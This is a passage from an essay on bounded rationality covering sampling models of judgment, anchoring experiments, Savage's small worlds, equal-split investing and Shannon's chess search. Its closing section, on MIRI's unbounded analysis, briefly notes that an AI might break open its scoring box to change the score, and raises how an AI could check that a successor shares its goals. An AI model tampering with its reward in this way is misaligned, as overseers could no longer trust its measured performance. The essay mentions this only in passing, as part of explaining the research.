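| 3 | 78.4% | 61.4% | 0.017 |
| 5 | 83.7% | 63.5% | 0.011 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 70% | – |

The table leaves out even numbers because a second sample either agrees with the first or produces a tie, so it is useless by itself. If each extra sample costs more than about 0.017 of the prize for being right, one sample is better than three. If a sample costs more than 0.08 of the prize, she should toss a coin instead.

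Vul and colleagues take into account the time each sample takes. Suppose our driver faces a long series of such choices, and each takes ten seconds to carry out and one second per sample. In an hour she will get about 180 right by tossing a coin, 190 with one sample per choice, and only 170 with three, because the extra thinking leaves time for fewer decisions. Vul and colleagues find that when the probability varies from one decision to the next, and a mistake loses as much as a correct choice wins, one sample is best as long as acting takes less than about ten times as long as sampling.

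This bears on the study in which students predicted life spans and film takings. Mozer and his colleagues thought that a model in which each person uses two remembered examples was different in kind from a Bayesian one. Vul and colleagues reply that a sensible Bayesian may find very few samples worth drawing. Sampling also explains why people might answer at random in proportion to their credences, as Lewandowsky and colleagues assumed, since a person who relies on one sample does just that.

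Vul and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people learnt to sort items into two categories. For each new item, the proportion of people who put it in a category closely matched the ideal reasoner's credence that it belonged there. But an individual's answers across seven new items looked as though they had adopted one or a few rules and stuck to them, whereas the ideal reasoner averages over all the possible rules. The ideal reasoner is again a better model of the group than of its members.

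### Who finds the best procedure?

A driver who knew that the bridge was faster with probability 0.7 would take it without sampling. So the modeller, rather than the driver, works out that one sample is best. Vul and colleagues reduce what the driver needs to know by averaging over all probabilities from 0.5 to 1, but somebody must still do the averaging and compare the results. In a richer problem, finding the best procedure may be harder than solving the problem itself. If the thinker looks for the best way of finding a procedure, she starts an infinite regress.

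Lieder and Griffiths reply that people never have to solve the formula. Evolution, childhood development and experience have already done most of the optimising and left us with simple rules that we can apply without knowing why they are good. Since these processes are limited too, Lieder and Griffiths expect people to be only approximately resource-rational. Even choosing between two rules takes effort, so a thinker who makes the best use of her mind on the whole will sometimes be too impulsive and sometimes think for too long.

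This stops the regress when we use the model to explain a habit people have had time to acquire. It is less helpful for a decision someone faces only once. Lieder and Griffiths accept that their method is hard to apply to new environments and rare situations, and that selection has little effect where many procedures do about equally well.

Another difficulty is that Vul and colleagues assume a person can draw the samples in the right proportions, which may be the hardest part of the task. They note that six variables could be causally connected in over three million ways. Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman write in *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring* that exact Bayesian inference is intractable in all but the simplest models, meaning that the computation soon takes an unrealistic amount of time. Bayesians usually answer that people approximate, but Vul and colleagues report a 2011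 argument by Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij that even an adequate approximation takes too much computation.

Assuming that each sample takes one second can hide the work needed to produce it. One second is reasonable for a driver who recalls last Tuesday's traffic, but not for someone who would have to search millions of causal structures to draw a single sample with the right probability.

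Bayesians can reply that such results concern inference in general, and that the problems people actually solve may be special cases whose structure makes them easier. This may well be true of many everyday problems, but the modeller should then say what that structure is and check that people's problems have it. Bayesians can also reply that people settle for poor samples, an idea Lieder and his co-authors have used to explain a well-known bias.

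### Stopping early

In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which they spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the number of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it stopped on. They then asked people to estimate the number of countries. The estimates leaned towards the number on the wheel, though it had nothing to do with Africa. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people start from such a number, the *anchor*, and don't adjust far enough from it.

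The resource-rational explanation uses a sampling method that computer scientists devised for intractable problems. The thinker starts with a guess, considers a change to it, accepts or rejects the change by a rule that is partly random, and repeats. If she continues for long enough, each guess comes up in proportion to its probability. Her early guesses lean towards the starting point, so stopping early saves time but leaves some bias. On this account, people should adjust further when errors are more serious and less when their time is more valuable.

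Lieder, Griffiths and Huys (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, tested this prediction with bus timetables. Participants saw when a bus had left on ten previous days, then predicted when a passenger would depart, given the time he reached the stop. They started each prediction with 100 points. Depending on the round, they lost 30 points per second, ten points per unit of error, both or neither. Everyone made 20 predictions under each arrangement. In the first experiment, the researchers recruited 30 people online and excluded six who had misunderstood the task. The stakes were small, since a perfect prediction was worth one cent.

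The researchers estimated each person's anchor from the pattern of her answers, then calculated how far she had moved from it towards the true departure time. In a second experiment, with 43 people after exclusions, they supplied the anchor by first asking whether the passenger would leave before or after a certain time. A later anchor raised the average prediction from 10.0 to 12.1 minutes after the first bus was due. The table gives the average adjustment as a share of the distance from the anchor to the true departure time.

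| | Errors free | Errors costly |
|---|---|---|
| Own anchor, time free | 43.6% | 57.8% |
| Own anchor, time costly | 19.6% | 42.5% |
| Supplied anchor, time free | 30.0% | 44.4% |
| Supplied anchor, time costly | 24.5% | 32.0% |

In both experiments, people adjusted further when errors were heavily penalised and less far when taking time was, as the account predicts. Time penalties would not affect an ideal reasoner who thinks without time or effort, so the new model captures something that the ideal model leaves out.

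The percentages don't show how close people came to the best trade-off. The true departure time was partly random, so even a perfect predictor would have fallen short of 100%. Any theory on which people try harder when effort is more worthwhile would also predict changes in the same direction. Lieder and colleagues say that separate statistical comparisons also favour their model over rival accounts. They acknowledge that, because they tested only two levels of each cost, they can't tell whether people adjust their effort gradually or just switch between a fast and a slow way of estimating.

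The rounds that penalised time but not errors are hard for the account to explain. People could win the most points in those rounds by clicking anywhere at once, yet they still moved a fifth to a quarter of the way towards the truth. Perhaps they disliked being wrong, or had formed a view before the clock mattered. Both are plausible, and a modeller could add either to the model's rewards and penalties. But a modeller who does this every time people depart from the optimum will always conclude that people are optimal.

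### Optimal under which limits?

Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, who had earlier accused Bayesian modellers of choosing convenient tasks, press this objection in a commentary printed with Lieder and Griffiths' article. They argue that a brain's structure limits everything it does, so in the extreme case the claim that it does the best it can within its limits is uninformative. They add that limits on computation don't explain why we recognise hundreds of faces from school but forget where we parked three hours ago, and don't seem to explain why people die taking selfies.

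Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs make a related complaint in another, friendlier commentary. The scarce resource is time in one model, memory in another, and the number of variables a person can consider in a third. If modellers can choose a new limit for each task, they may end up with just-so stories. Bates and his colleagues would use a single limit throughout, on how much information a mental system can carry.

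Lieder and Griffiths answer that time and memory are different limits, and that modellers must either measure a limit independently or test it afterwards. Modellers should judge a model with an assumed limit by how well it predicts results that nobody used to build it. This is the right rule, but they admit that it is hard to follow. In practice, modellers often estimate the limits from the behaviour they are trying to explain.

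Some of the work they review does follow the rule. A computer program searched for the best strategy for choosing among gambles when looking up each payoff takes effort. When the stakes were low and one outcome was much more likely than the rest, it found a strategy that psychologists had not described. The chooser looks only at the payoffs for the most likely outcome and takes the first gamble whose payoff is high enough. In a follow-up experiment, people used this strategy on the kind of problem where it was best.

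Other studies have found that people fall short of the optimum, so the method doesn't always make people look optimal. In one planning task, people achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between good decisions and time, and matched the best strategy on about 55% of their steps. When judging which way dots were moving, people gathered too much evidence before deciding.

Lieder and Griffiths are less convincing about memory. They suggest that our memories may suit the environment in which humans evolved, where recognising people mattered and ten-digit numbers didn't exist. That could be true, but they are changing the assumed environment after seeing the result, which was the original complaint about rational analysis. They argue more convincingly that a few fatal selfies can't refute a claim about how well a procedure works on average.

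### Limits on logic

In the driving example, a limited person has trouble working out an ideal reasoner's credence of 0.7. Philosophers have also tried to build the thinker's limits into the model's credences by dropping the assumption of logical omniscience.

Ian Hacking made an early attempt to build in these limits in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967). He observed that someone can know one statement, know that it implies another, and still not know the second because she has never put the two together. So he asked what is possible as far as the person knows, rather than what is logically possible. A mathematician could then coherently have a credence of 0.5 in Fermat's Last Theorem before anyone had proved it. She could also change that credence by working through a proof, without making a new observation.

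The drawback is that the probability axioms now apply only to connections a person has noticed. Yasho's opinions about Sonya count as coherent until he sees that being both an activist and an accountant implies being an accountant, but a bookmaker who has already seen this can still take his money. The less logic someone knows, the easier it is for her to count as coherent, which is odd for a standard of rationality.

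Daniel Garber kept more of the standard model in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983). He wanted to explain why Mercury's orbit supported Einstein's theory of general relativity. Astronomers had known for decades that the orbit shifted slightly more than Newton's theory predicted. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounted for the shift, and physicists took this as strong evidence for the theory. But someone already certain of the shift cannot raise her credence in the theory by conditionalising on the shift.

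Garber answers that physicists learnt a different fact, that the theory entails the shift. He adds the sentence "the theory entails the shift" to the reasoner's language and treats it as a simple unit, so that she can be uncertain about it. Suppose her credence in the theory is 0.2, and she thinks there is a 60% chance that the theory entails the shift if it is true and a 30% chance if it is false. When she learns that it does, she conditionalises, and her credence in the theory rises to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.24), or one third.

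But she would be just as coherent if the 60% and the 30% were swapped, and the same discovery would then lower her credence to 11%. Garber puts few conditions on the new sentence. The main one is that the reasoner gives no credence to the theory being true and entailing the shift while the shift doesn't happen. So his model allows a logical discovery to count as evidence, but doesn't explain why this one should favour Einstein. The reasoner must also still recognise every consequence that follows from how sentences are combined with "and", "or" and "not". No known method can check those quickly in every case, so no human could match her. Theorists of logical induction later tried to say how credences in unproved statements should improve as a reasoner computes for longer.

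### Truer, or just different?

The resource-rational driver is more like a real one than the ideal reasoner is, because thinking uses up her resources. But the model required new unrealistic assumptions about her, namely that she draws her samples in exactly the right proportions, that each sample uses the same amount of resources, and that she takes exactly the best number of them. Lieder and Griffiths say that, at worst, their approach could offer only "slightly less unrealistic as-if explanations".

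The resource-rational model is still the better one for questions about effort. The ideal reasoner doesn't predict how people will respond to time pressure, and the anchoring experiments suggest that the resource-rational model at least gets the direction right. We still need the ideal reasoner to determine which answer is correct. We could calculate that a driver who takes one sample is right 58% of the time only because we had assumed the probability of 0.7.

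This fits Carr's account of rationality, in which we use one ranking and hold different limits fixed. Lieder and Griffiths are less clear about what kind of standard they propose. In one passage they describe resource rationality as a modelling device and not a new norm, but in another they suggest redefining "cognitive bias" as a departure from resource rationality. Redefining the term would be premature while the limits are mostly guesses. We could excuse almost any answer a gynaecologist gave to the screening question by supposing she had little enough time, even though the patient's chance of being ill would still be about 9%.

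Replacing an unrealistic assumption doesn't always make a model more realistic. Thorstad gives an example from Greco's book that involves *common knowledge*. A group has common knowledge of something when everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on without end. Since nobody can think an endless series of thoughts, some theorists stop the series after a few levels. Greco points out that, by one common measure of complexity, stopping the series attributes a more complicated state of mind to people than the endless series does.

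A mistaken limit can also do harm when someone uses the model to give advice. Lieder and Griffiths hope to teach people procedures that suit their minds, and they warn that a memory strategy designed for someone who can hold seven items at once might be disastrous for someone who can hold only four.

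## When does a model fail as a guide to one's own decisions?

Someone who uses a model to make her own decisions may discover a mistake only after acting on it, whereas a researcher who models a participant's memory incorrectly can revise the model after the experiment. The decision-maker also has to build the model herself, so she must decide which possibilities to include before she can calculate anything.

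The statistician Leonard Savage uses an omelette to show what a model of a decision contains in *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954). A cook has five good eggs in a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. The *states* are the possibilities she is uncertain about, the *acts* are her options, and every act has a consequence in every state.

| | Egg is good | Egg is rotten |
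|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette, five good eggs lost |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, one good egg wasted | Five-egg omelette |

Savage proved that anyone whose preferences among acts obey his axioms chooses as if she maximised *expected utility*, the average value to her of an act's possible consequences, weighted by her credences in the states. Suppose each egg in the omelette is worth 10 points to the cook and washing up subtracts 1. She should use the bowl if she thinks the chance that the egg is rotten is below 2%, throw the egg away if she thinks it is above 90%, and use the saucer in between.

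### Leaping and crossing bridges

Savage uses "look before you leap" to mean choosing now, once and for all, a plan that covers everything that might happen, and "cross that bridge when you come to it" to mean leaving a decision until it arises.

Taken to its extreme, the principle "look before you leap" would mean choosing a policy for the rest of one's life, down to the smallest detail, after considering every possible state of the world. Savage calls this "utterly ridiculous" because no human could do anything like it. He says we cannot even plan a picnic or play chess this way, however far we sensibly narrow the possibilities.

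Savage still defended the principle of looking before you leap. In his view, people who cross bridges as they come to them are restricting their attention to a *small world*, in which they can look before they leap. The cook, for example, thinks about one egg and ignores the rest of her life. Savage could offer no rules for choosing a small world, and doubted that anyone could state complete ones. He thought the choice took judgment and experience, but that people get plenty of practice at it and largely agree.

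If the cook notices that she has left something out, she can enlarge her small world. For example, she might not know whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelette. Savage then replaces her two states with four, one for each combination of whether the egg is good or rotten and whether a rotten egg would spoil the omelette.

His other worry was about consequences. Suppose a man called Jones is choosing between a sedan, a convertible and keeping his $1,000. The convertible's value to him depends on whether he gets a long holiday somewhere warm, whether anyone in his family falls ill, and what happens to prices, but the obvious small world treats it as a prize with a definite value.

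Savage showed that a small world like this can satisfy all his axioms and still give the wrong probabilities. Suppose Jones is 50% confident that the summer will be dry, and the convertible would be worth three times as much to him in a dry summer as in a wet one. He would much rather have a free ticket that wins the car if the summer is dry than one that wins it if the summer is wet. Anyone who assumes the car has a fixed value must attribute this preference to a higher credence in a dry summer. Savage's formula then gives that credence as 75%, or (3 × 0.5) / (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5), although Jones's preferences are coherent and his actual credence is 50%. The problem doesn't arise with numbers drawn from a lottery drum, because they don't affect what a car is worth. Savage thought people were unlikely to be misled like this, but he couldn't find a practical test for the problem and called this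 "ground for caution".

The economist Ken Binmore sets a stricter limit, and thinks Bayesian decision theory can advise us only in small worlds. According to *Making decisions in large worlds*, a reasoner in a small world has already considered every piece of news she might receive and adjusted her opinions until they all fit together. When news arrives, she conditionalises only to keep track of what she has already decided. If some news could still make her think of a possibility she had never considered, she is in a large world, and Binmore thinks we must look beyond Bayesian decision theory for advice.

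In Probability Management's *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), Savage's son similarly says that his father thought the method could find optimal choices only in small worlds. Savage's own words are a little more permissive than Binmore's. He reserved "utterly ridiculous" for planning a whole life, and he thought people could often treat part of a large world as if it were small. Few decisions outside casinos and simple games meet Binmore's condition, while many more meet Savage's, but only if the person has chosen the small world well, and she may be unable to tell whether she has.

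### A missing hypothesis

Suppose Lena's electricity bills have been rising. She is 60% confident that her old water heater is the cause and 40% confident that it is the cold weather. Then she gets a bill for ten times the usual amount. She thinks there was a 1% chance of such a bill if the heater is the cause, and a 0.1% chance if the weather is. Multiplying each credence by the corresponding chance gives 0.006 for the heater and 0.0004 for the weather. The heater's share of the total is 94%, so Lena prepares to buy a new heater.

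A friend asks whether the supplier might be misreading the meter. Lena would have given this a credence of 5% if she had thought of it. A misreading would produce a bill like hers half the time. She adds this possibility to the model, scales down her other two starting credences in proportion, and recalculates.

| Explanation | Chance of such a bill | With two explanations | With three explanations |
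|---|---|---|---|
| Old water heater | 1% | 60% → 94% | 57% → 18% |
| Cold weather | 0.1% | 40% → 6% | 38% → 1% |
| Misread meter | 50% | not considered | 5% → 80% |

Lena's first calculation contained no mistake, and nothing in it indicated this. Conditionalising makes the credences add up to 1 again, so when every explanation on the list fits badly, the least bad one can end up with nearly all the credence. More time or computing power would not have helped, because Lena would still have reached 94% with the same list.

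She could have noticed that her model gave such a large bill a probability of only 0.64%. That is a reason to look for another explanation, but it doesn't show that one exists. A bill for exactly $83.17 is also improbable, and nobody would question the model after receiving one.

Lena could have set aside 5% for "something else". But to conditionalise, she would have needed to say how likely the bill was if something else was to blame. A chance of 0.1% leaves the probability that the heater is to blame at 93%, whereas a chance of 50% lowers it to 18%. She can't sensibly choose between these figures until she has some idea of what else might be to blame.

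Savage's account of small worlds helps to explain what went wrong. He forms a smaller world by ignoring distinctions between states, as when the cook doesn't ask which hen laid the egg. He also allows people to drop a state that they regard as virtually impossible, but Lena dropped one to which she would have given a 5% probability. Greco's modest modeller would tell her to build a larger model, which was easy once her friend had mentioned the meter.

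### Fourteen investment models and an equal split

An investor choosing among 25 funds can list all her options and still choose badly, because she has to estimate how they will perform. In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz worked out the best way to divide money among risky assets for someone who cares only about the average return and how much it varies. To use his solution, she needs the expected return and volatility of each fund, and the correlation between every pair. For 25 funds that is 350 numbers, which investors usually estimate from past returns.

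In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) compared 14 such models, many of them designed to cope with poor estimates, with the 1/N rule, which needs no estimates and divides the money equally among the N assets available. Across seven datasets, none of the models was consistently better than the equal split when judged by the amount of trading, the guaranteed return an investor would accept in exchange for the portfolio, and the *Sharpe ratio*, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by its volatility.

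*1/N* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2006), an earlier draft of the study, reports how Markowitz's original model did. The table gives monthly Sharpe ratios for three of the datasets. The middle column is for an investor who knew the whole period's returns in advance, and the last is for one who had only the previous ten years of data each month.

| Assets | Equal split | Markowitz, with hindsight | Markowitz, with past data only |
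|---|---|---|---|
| Sectors of the S&P 500 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| International share indexes | 0.13 | 0.21 | −0.07 |
| US shares grouped by size and book value | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.00 |

The optimal portfolio chosen with hindsight did far better than the equal split, but investors who had to rely on past data did worse than the equal split.

An example from the draft shows how much damage a small error can do. Two shares each have an expected return of 8% a year and a volatility of 20%, and they move almost exactly together, with a correlation of 0.99. The best split is half and half. But if the investor overestimates the first share's return as 9%, following the model means putting 635% of her money into it and −535% into the second. With $1,000, she would borrow $5,350 worth of the second share, sell it, and put $6,350 into the first. She would expect to earn about 14% a year, but the true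 expected return would still be 8%, and her volatility would have risen from 20% to about 26%. With real data on industries, following Markowitz's model would at one point have meant betting almost 38,000 times the investor's wealth against a single industry.

DeMiguel and his co-authors also calculated how much history Markowitz's model would need to beat the equal split. With figures typical of the US stock market, it would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of returns for 25 assets and about 6,000 months (500 years) for 50. Investors normally use 60 or 120 months. Few would have such long records, and the market would also need to have behaved the same way throughout.

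The researchers say they use the equal split only as a benchmark and are not recommending it. They expect optimising models to outperform it when the data go back a long way, when there are few assets, and when the best portfolio is much better than an equal one.

*In Defense of Optimization* (2010), a reply by Mark Kritzman, Sébastien Page and David Turkington, attributes the result to poor inputs rather than to optimisation. Ten years of returns can make an asset look absurdly good or bad, and an optimiser uses whatever figures people give it. Kritzman and his co-authors report that optimised portfolios usually beat equally weighted ones when the expected returns come from longer histories or simple, plausible assumptions.

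Gigerenzer, who recommended natural frequencies to the gynaecologists, reads the study as evidence that a simple rule can do better than an optimising model because it ignores information. He thinks optimisation suits situations where people know the risks, and simple rules often do better where people have to guess them. He wants researchers to ask which kind of rule works in which environment.

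Both readings attribute the losses to bad estimates, and DeMiguel and colleagues find that errors in estimating expected returns do much more harm than errors in estimating how the assets vary together. The dispute is over whether investors can get better estimates. Yuan and Zhou, in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, list many later attempts to overcome the problem, but Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*, repeated the comparison and found that the optimising strategies still did not systematically beat the equal split. Kritzman and colleagues are right that the mathematics is sound, but that does little to help an investor who has no better estimates to put into it.

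Gigerenzer's simple rule of dividing money equally among assets also requires someone to choose the assets first. The researchers supplied broad groups of shares that were already diversified, but someone who split her savings equally among 25 struggling airlines would not have that diversification.

### Most of the work comes first

David Chapman, whose objections to an ultimate criterion of good thinking prompted the dispute over laws and tools, believes that choosing what goes into a model often takes most of the effort. In "How To Think Real Good" (2013), an essay on his website Meaningness, he points out that people can't apply Bayesian methods until they have specified the hypotheses, what counts as evidence and, for a decision, the possible actions. After that, only arithmetic remains, but the theory doesn't explain how to make those choices.

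Chapman argues that there are too many hypotheses to consider them all, as a Bayesian might say we should. For every grain of sand in the universe, there is a hypothesis that this grain alone causes manic depression. Logic doesn't rule out any of these hypotheses, but we dismiss them all without listing them because we already know something about sand and about illness.

Chapman thinks a good formulation has to include the distinctions that the solution depends on and leave out most of the others. His best example comes from the early 1990s, when he worked on predicting which molecules would make good drugs. A drug works by fitting into a slot in a protein, so its shape matters. Chemists' models predicted badly because they described which atoms were bonded to which but left out the shape. Another group divided space into tiny cubes and recorded whether each was inside the molecule. This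 captured the shape but produced so many numbers that the statistical method fitted chance patterns in the data, much as the investment models did. Chapman's colleague Ajay Jain instead measured the distance from each of several fixed points to the nearest part of the molecule's surface, which Chapman says worked dramatically well.

Chapman also doubts that people need to plan as much as decision theorists suppose. Someone scrambling eggs can look in the pan and see what to do next. Chapman and a colleague, Phil Agre, wrote programs that similarly coped with uncertain surroundings by checking the relevant facts at the moment of acting, without representing probabilities. This is an argument for leaving decisions until they arise, but Savage's theory also covers looking before acting. A cook can use it to work out when breaking an egg into a saucer to inspect it is worth the extra washing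 up.

Chapman's evidence comes from a few projects in his own career, and he calls the essay an off-the-cuff "brain dump". He also makes the later stages sound too easy. Gigerenzer gave his gynaecologists the hypotheses and all the figures, and most of them still got the wrong answer. The investment researchers had a well-defined problem but could not estimate the numbers. Still, Chapman's argument fits Lena's case exactly, because her friend's question about the meter helped her more than any calculation could have without it.

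### What explicit probabilities add

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, is more enthusiastic about putting numbers on everyday decisions. His *Bayesian Mindset* begins with an offer of travel insurance for $10. He thinks there is a 1% chance that he will use it, in which case it will refund a $500 air fare. The policy is therefore worth $5 to him, so he shouldn't buy it.

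Writing this down makes it easy to see what would change the decision. He should buy the policy if the chance of using it is above 2%, which is close enough to his rough guess of 1% that he should think again. Someone else can also see what he left out. Suppose the policy also covers hospital bills, and he has a one in 10,000 chance of facing a $100,000 bill. This cover is worth another $10, so he should buy the policy after all.

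Karnofsky thinks that probabilities and values can also clarify disagreements. He describes a US House of Representatives debate about spending, in which a Democrat spoke about families in need and a Republican about the wages of future generations. He couldn't tell whether they disagreed about what the spending would do or about which of its effects mattered more. If each side had stated its probabilities and values separately, listeners would have known which it was, and could later have checked whose predictions were better.

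To find a credence, he imagines a ticket that pays $100 if, say, fully self-driving cars are on sale by 2030. When he wrote the essay, he would not have paid $80 for it or sold it for $20, so his credence was between 20% and 80%. The example of Jones's convertible suggests a limit to this method. A ticket that pays $100 if prices soar is worth less than it seems, because the $100 will buy less by then. People who forget this will underestimate their own credence in high inflation.

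Karnofsky reports that people can learn fairly quickly to be *calibrated*, meaning that events they give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. He says that estimating probabilities and making bets has taught him almost never to rule out a possibility that someone else is arguing for. That habit would have helped Lena if she had had someone to argue with.

He also describes several costs:

- *Neglected knowledge.* People may give too little weight to things they can't express as predictions. An experienced manager may expect trouble when an employee has two bosses, without being able to say what will go wrong.
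- *Modesty probabilities.* People often give an outlandish possibility a chance of 1% or 10% because they are wary of being overconfident. If the stakes are large enough, this made-up figure can dominate the whole calculation.
- *A poor fit for some people.* Some people achieve a lot by being overconfident, by following convention or by backing the right colleagues. Karnofsky thinks that we misunderstand them if we insist on asking which probabilities they were acting on.

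He recommends the full procedure only for important decisions with a fairly clear goal, where ordinary rules of thumb are unreliable, as in the early months of the Covid pandemic, when there were few to go by. In early 2021 he estimated that meeting two friends indoors carried a one in 2,000 chance of infection, and that an infection would be as bad as losing 80 days of life. The visit therefore meant an expected loss of about an hour of life, which he could weigh against the pleasure of seeing them. But he describes the method as an early-stage idea with little evidence behind it and a limited track record.

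Calibration is the easiest of his claimed benefits to test, but a person can be well calibrated on the questions she asks and still fail to ask the one that matters. Explicit calculation can discourage her from looking for that question. Lena's first model split 100% of her credence between the heater and the weather, so under that model she had nothing to gain from asking what else might explain the bill. She considered the meter only because her friend happened to mention it.

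## What can be learnt from a reasoner with unlimited computing power?

Lena's calculation misled her because she had left out an explanation. Chess players can't make that mistake, since the rules fix every position and every legal move, but nobody can work through all the possibilities. Some theorists first ask how a player with unlimited computing power would choose a move, and then what an ordinary player can learn from the answer.

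### Poe's argument and Shannon's tree

According to History of Information, Edgar Allan Poe published an article in April 1836 about the Turk, a chess-playing machine he had seen a few weeks earlier in Richmond, Virginia. A figure in Turkish dress sat at a wooden box and moved the pieces with its left hand. Before each game, the showman opened the doors of the box to reveal wheels and levers. The figure usually won.

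Poe believed that a person was operating the Turk, a chess-playing figure, and one of his arguments implied that no machine could play chess. In *The Works of Edgar Allan Poe, Volume 4*, he contrasts the Turk with Charles Babbage's calculating machine. In a calculation, the data determine the second step, which determines the third, and so on to the answer. In chess, no move has to follow from the one before, and the opponent can do as he likes. Poe thought this proved mathematically that a mind was controlling the figure.

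Poe was right about the Turk, which had a chess master hidden inside. But a machine can play chess by following a rule that supplies a reply to every position, even if the course of the game isn't known in advance. The opponent's choices only determine which reply comes next. Poe's mistake was easy to make in 1836, because the machine he knew about could not use the result of one operation to select the next. Babbage later designed that ability into his Analytical Engine.

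Claude Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, described a rule that would play perfectly. The player considers every legal move, every reply to it, and so on to the end of every possible game. Every game ends, because fifty moves without a capture or pawn move make a draw. The player then works backwards. Suppose only two moves remain, one by White and one by Black, and each side has three options.

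| White's move | Black's reply 1 | Black's reply 2 | Black's reply 3 | Result if Black plays well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | White wins | White wins | Black wins | Black wins |
| B | Draw | White wins | Draw | Draw |
| C | White wins | Black wins | White wins | Black wins |

A and C each lead to a White win after two of Black's three possible replies, but Black will choose the third. White should therefore play B, which makes the position before White's move a draw. The player can now treat that position as settled and repeat the calculation for the move before it, and so on back to the start of the game.

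Nobody can choose a chess move by examining every possible continuation to the end of the game. There are usually about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives about 1,000 possibilities, and 40 moves by each side give about 10^120. Shannon estimated that a computer examining one variation per microsecond would need over 10^90 years to choose its first move, which was cautious, since the division gives about 10^106. He imagined a game between two players with unlimited intellects, who would survey the pieces before either one resigned or they agreed to a draw. Their approach is an extreme case of Savage's "look before you leap".

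For a practical program, Shannon kept the method of working backwards but applied it only a few moves ahead. The program compares scores instead of final results, counting nine points for a queen, five for a rook and so on. Even looking three moves ahead for each side means scoring about a billion positions, so he suggested following only the most forceful lines. In one experiment he cites, a chess master examined just 44 positions before choosing a move. Shannon still thought a program should suit the computer rather than copy the master, because computers are fast and accurate but poor at recognising patterns.

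Programmers needed further ideas before the computer Deep Blue could beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, forty-seven years later. The table illustrates one of them, alpha–beta pruning. Once the program has calculated that B secures a draw and that reply 2 to C wins for Black, it can skip reply 3, because C is already worse than B. Programmers know that this shortcut is safe because it always gives the same answer as the full search.

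Shannon also proved, without searching, that if players were allowed to pass, White could always get at least a draw with perfect play. If White has a winning first move, White plays it. If not, White passes, and Black faces the same position in mirror image, so Black has no winning move either.

### A computer the size of Jupiter

*Unbounded analysis* is the study of how one would solve a problem with unlimited computing power. The case for it starts by comparing Poe and Shannon. Neither had a computer that could play chess well, but Shannon could describe a program that would play perfectly on a large enough machine. Poe could not have described one, however large the machine, because he didn't understand what the task involved.

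Notation can conceal this kind of confusion. Suppose a programmer says her chess program will choose the move with the greatest ideal goodness, G. She can write the parts that display the board and accept the opponent's moves, but she can't write the part that calculates G, because she hasn't defined it. She discovers what she doesn't understand by trying to write a complete program, even one that no computer could finish running.

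The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) worked on making future artificial intelligence safe. In *MIRI's Approach*, Nate Soares (2015) chooses research problems by asking which would remain even if that challenge were much simpler. For example, he says that nobody knew how to program a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to robotic factories, to pursue the single goal of making as much diamond as possible.

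He compares this with an indestructible box that shows a picture, asks questions about it and scores the answers. Here we do know how to use unlimited computing power. The computer treats every program up to some length as a hypothesis about the box, discards those that contradict what it has observed, and gives the answers that the remaining programs predict will score well. Simpler programs get more weight. The computer can use a hypothesis without analysing how it works, because the score is part of the output. The box must be indestructible because the best way to get a high score might otherwise be to break it open and change the score.

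A computer with unlimited power that was asked to make diamond wouldn't receive a score for how much it had made. It would have to identify the carbon atoms and the bonds between them in each of its hypotheses about the world. It would also have to keep making diamond after discovering that atoms consist of smaller particles. Imagining such a computer exposes the problem of how to describe the world at several levels and keep track of the same thing across all of them. Someone working with real robots and slow computers could easily have missed this problem.

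Soares supports the approach with historical examples. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church developed the theory of computation before there were computers, and Andrey Kolmogorov gave probability a rigorous foundation after centuries of paradoxes. These precedents are impressive, but Soares chose them because they succeeded. To estimate how often the approach works, we would also need to count the formal theories that produced nothing useful.

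In the comments below the essay, a reader, Jacob Cannell, objected that fields such as computer graphics rely on many approximations, which people compare by experiment. Soares answered that the builders of expert systems, programs with large collections of handwritten rules, could have made the same defence in the 1970s. Judea Pearl and others then worked out how to represent uncertainty with networks of probabilities, which made a whole class of improvised solutions obsolete. Cannell replied that this had happened in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, and that in most others handwritten rules survived until neural networks replaced them.

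Soares expected a programmer from the future to be able to explain how her system builds its picture of the world. He also considered that she might admit she didn't know, and say only that it was a big neural network she had trained for a long time. The second answer has turned out to be closer to the truth. Li and Teng observe in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) that researchers still don't fully understand why language models acquire such broad abilities from learning to predict text. Researchers can evidently build capable systems without first solving the problem in principle. This counts against Soares's suggestion that someone who couldn't program the Jupiter-sized computer isn't ready to design a practical system. It doesn't refute his main concern, that people would build powerful systems without understanding them well enough to rely on them.

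The most obvious drawback of unbounded analysis is that nobody can run the program. A programmer whose code crashes learns of her mistake at once, but a mistake in a program that exists only on paper can survive until a reader spots it. Defenders of the method acknowledge this, along with two ways in which a theorist can appear to solve a problem while avoiding it:

- *Assuming the hard part away.* Suppose we want to know how a program could judge whether a successor it has designed will share its goals. If we let it simulate the successor exactly, the answer is easy. But then it must be larger than the successor, and we have learnt nothing about how it could judge one as powerful as itself.
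- *Giving the hard part a name.* Suppose we know how a program should choose actions that affect the outside world, but not how it should treat actions that would damage the program itself. We could add a term to the formula for the value of those effects. Unless we can say how to calculate the term, we have only labelled the gap.

A warning sign in both cases is that the paper was too easy to write.

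### Predicting with every program

The method for the indestructible box comes from a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It solves Lena's problem by including every explanation that a computer program can express.

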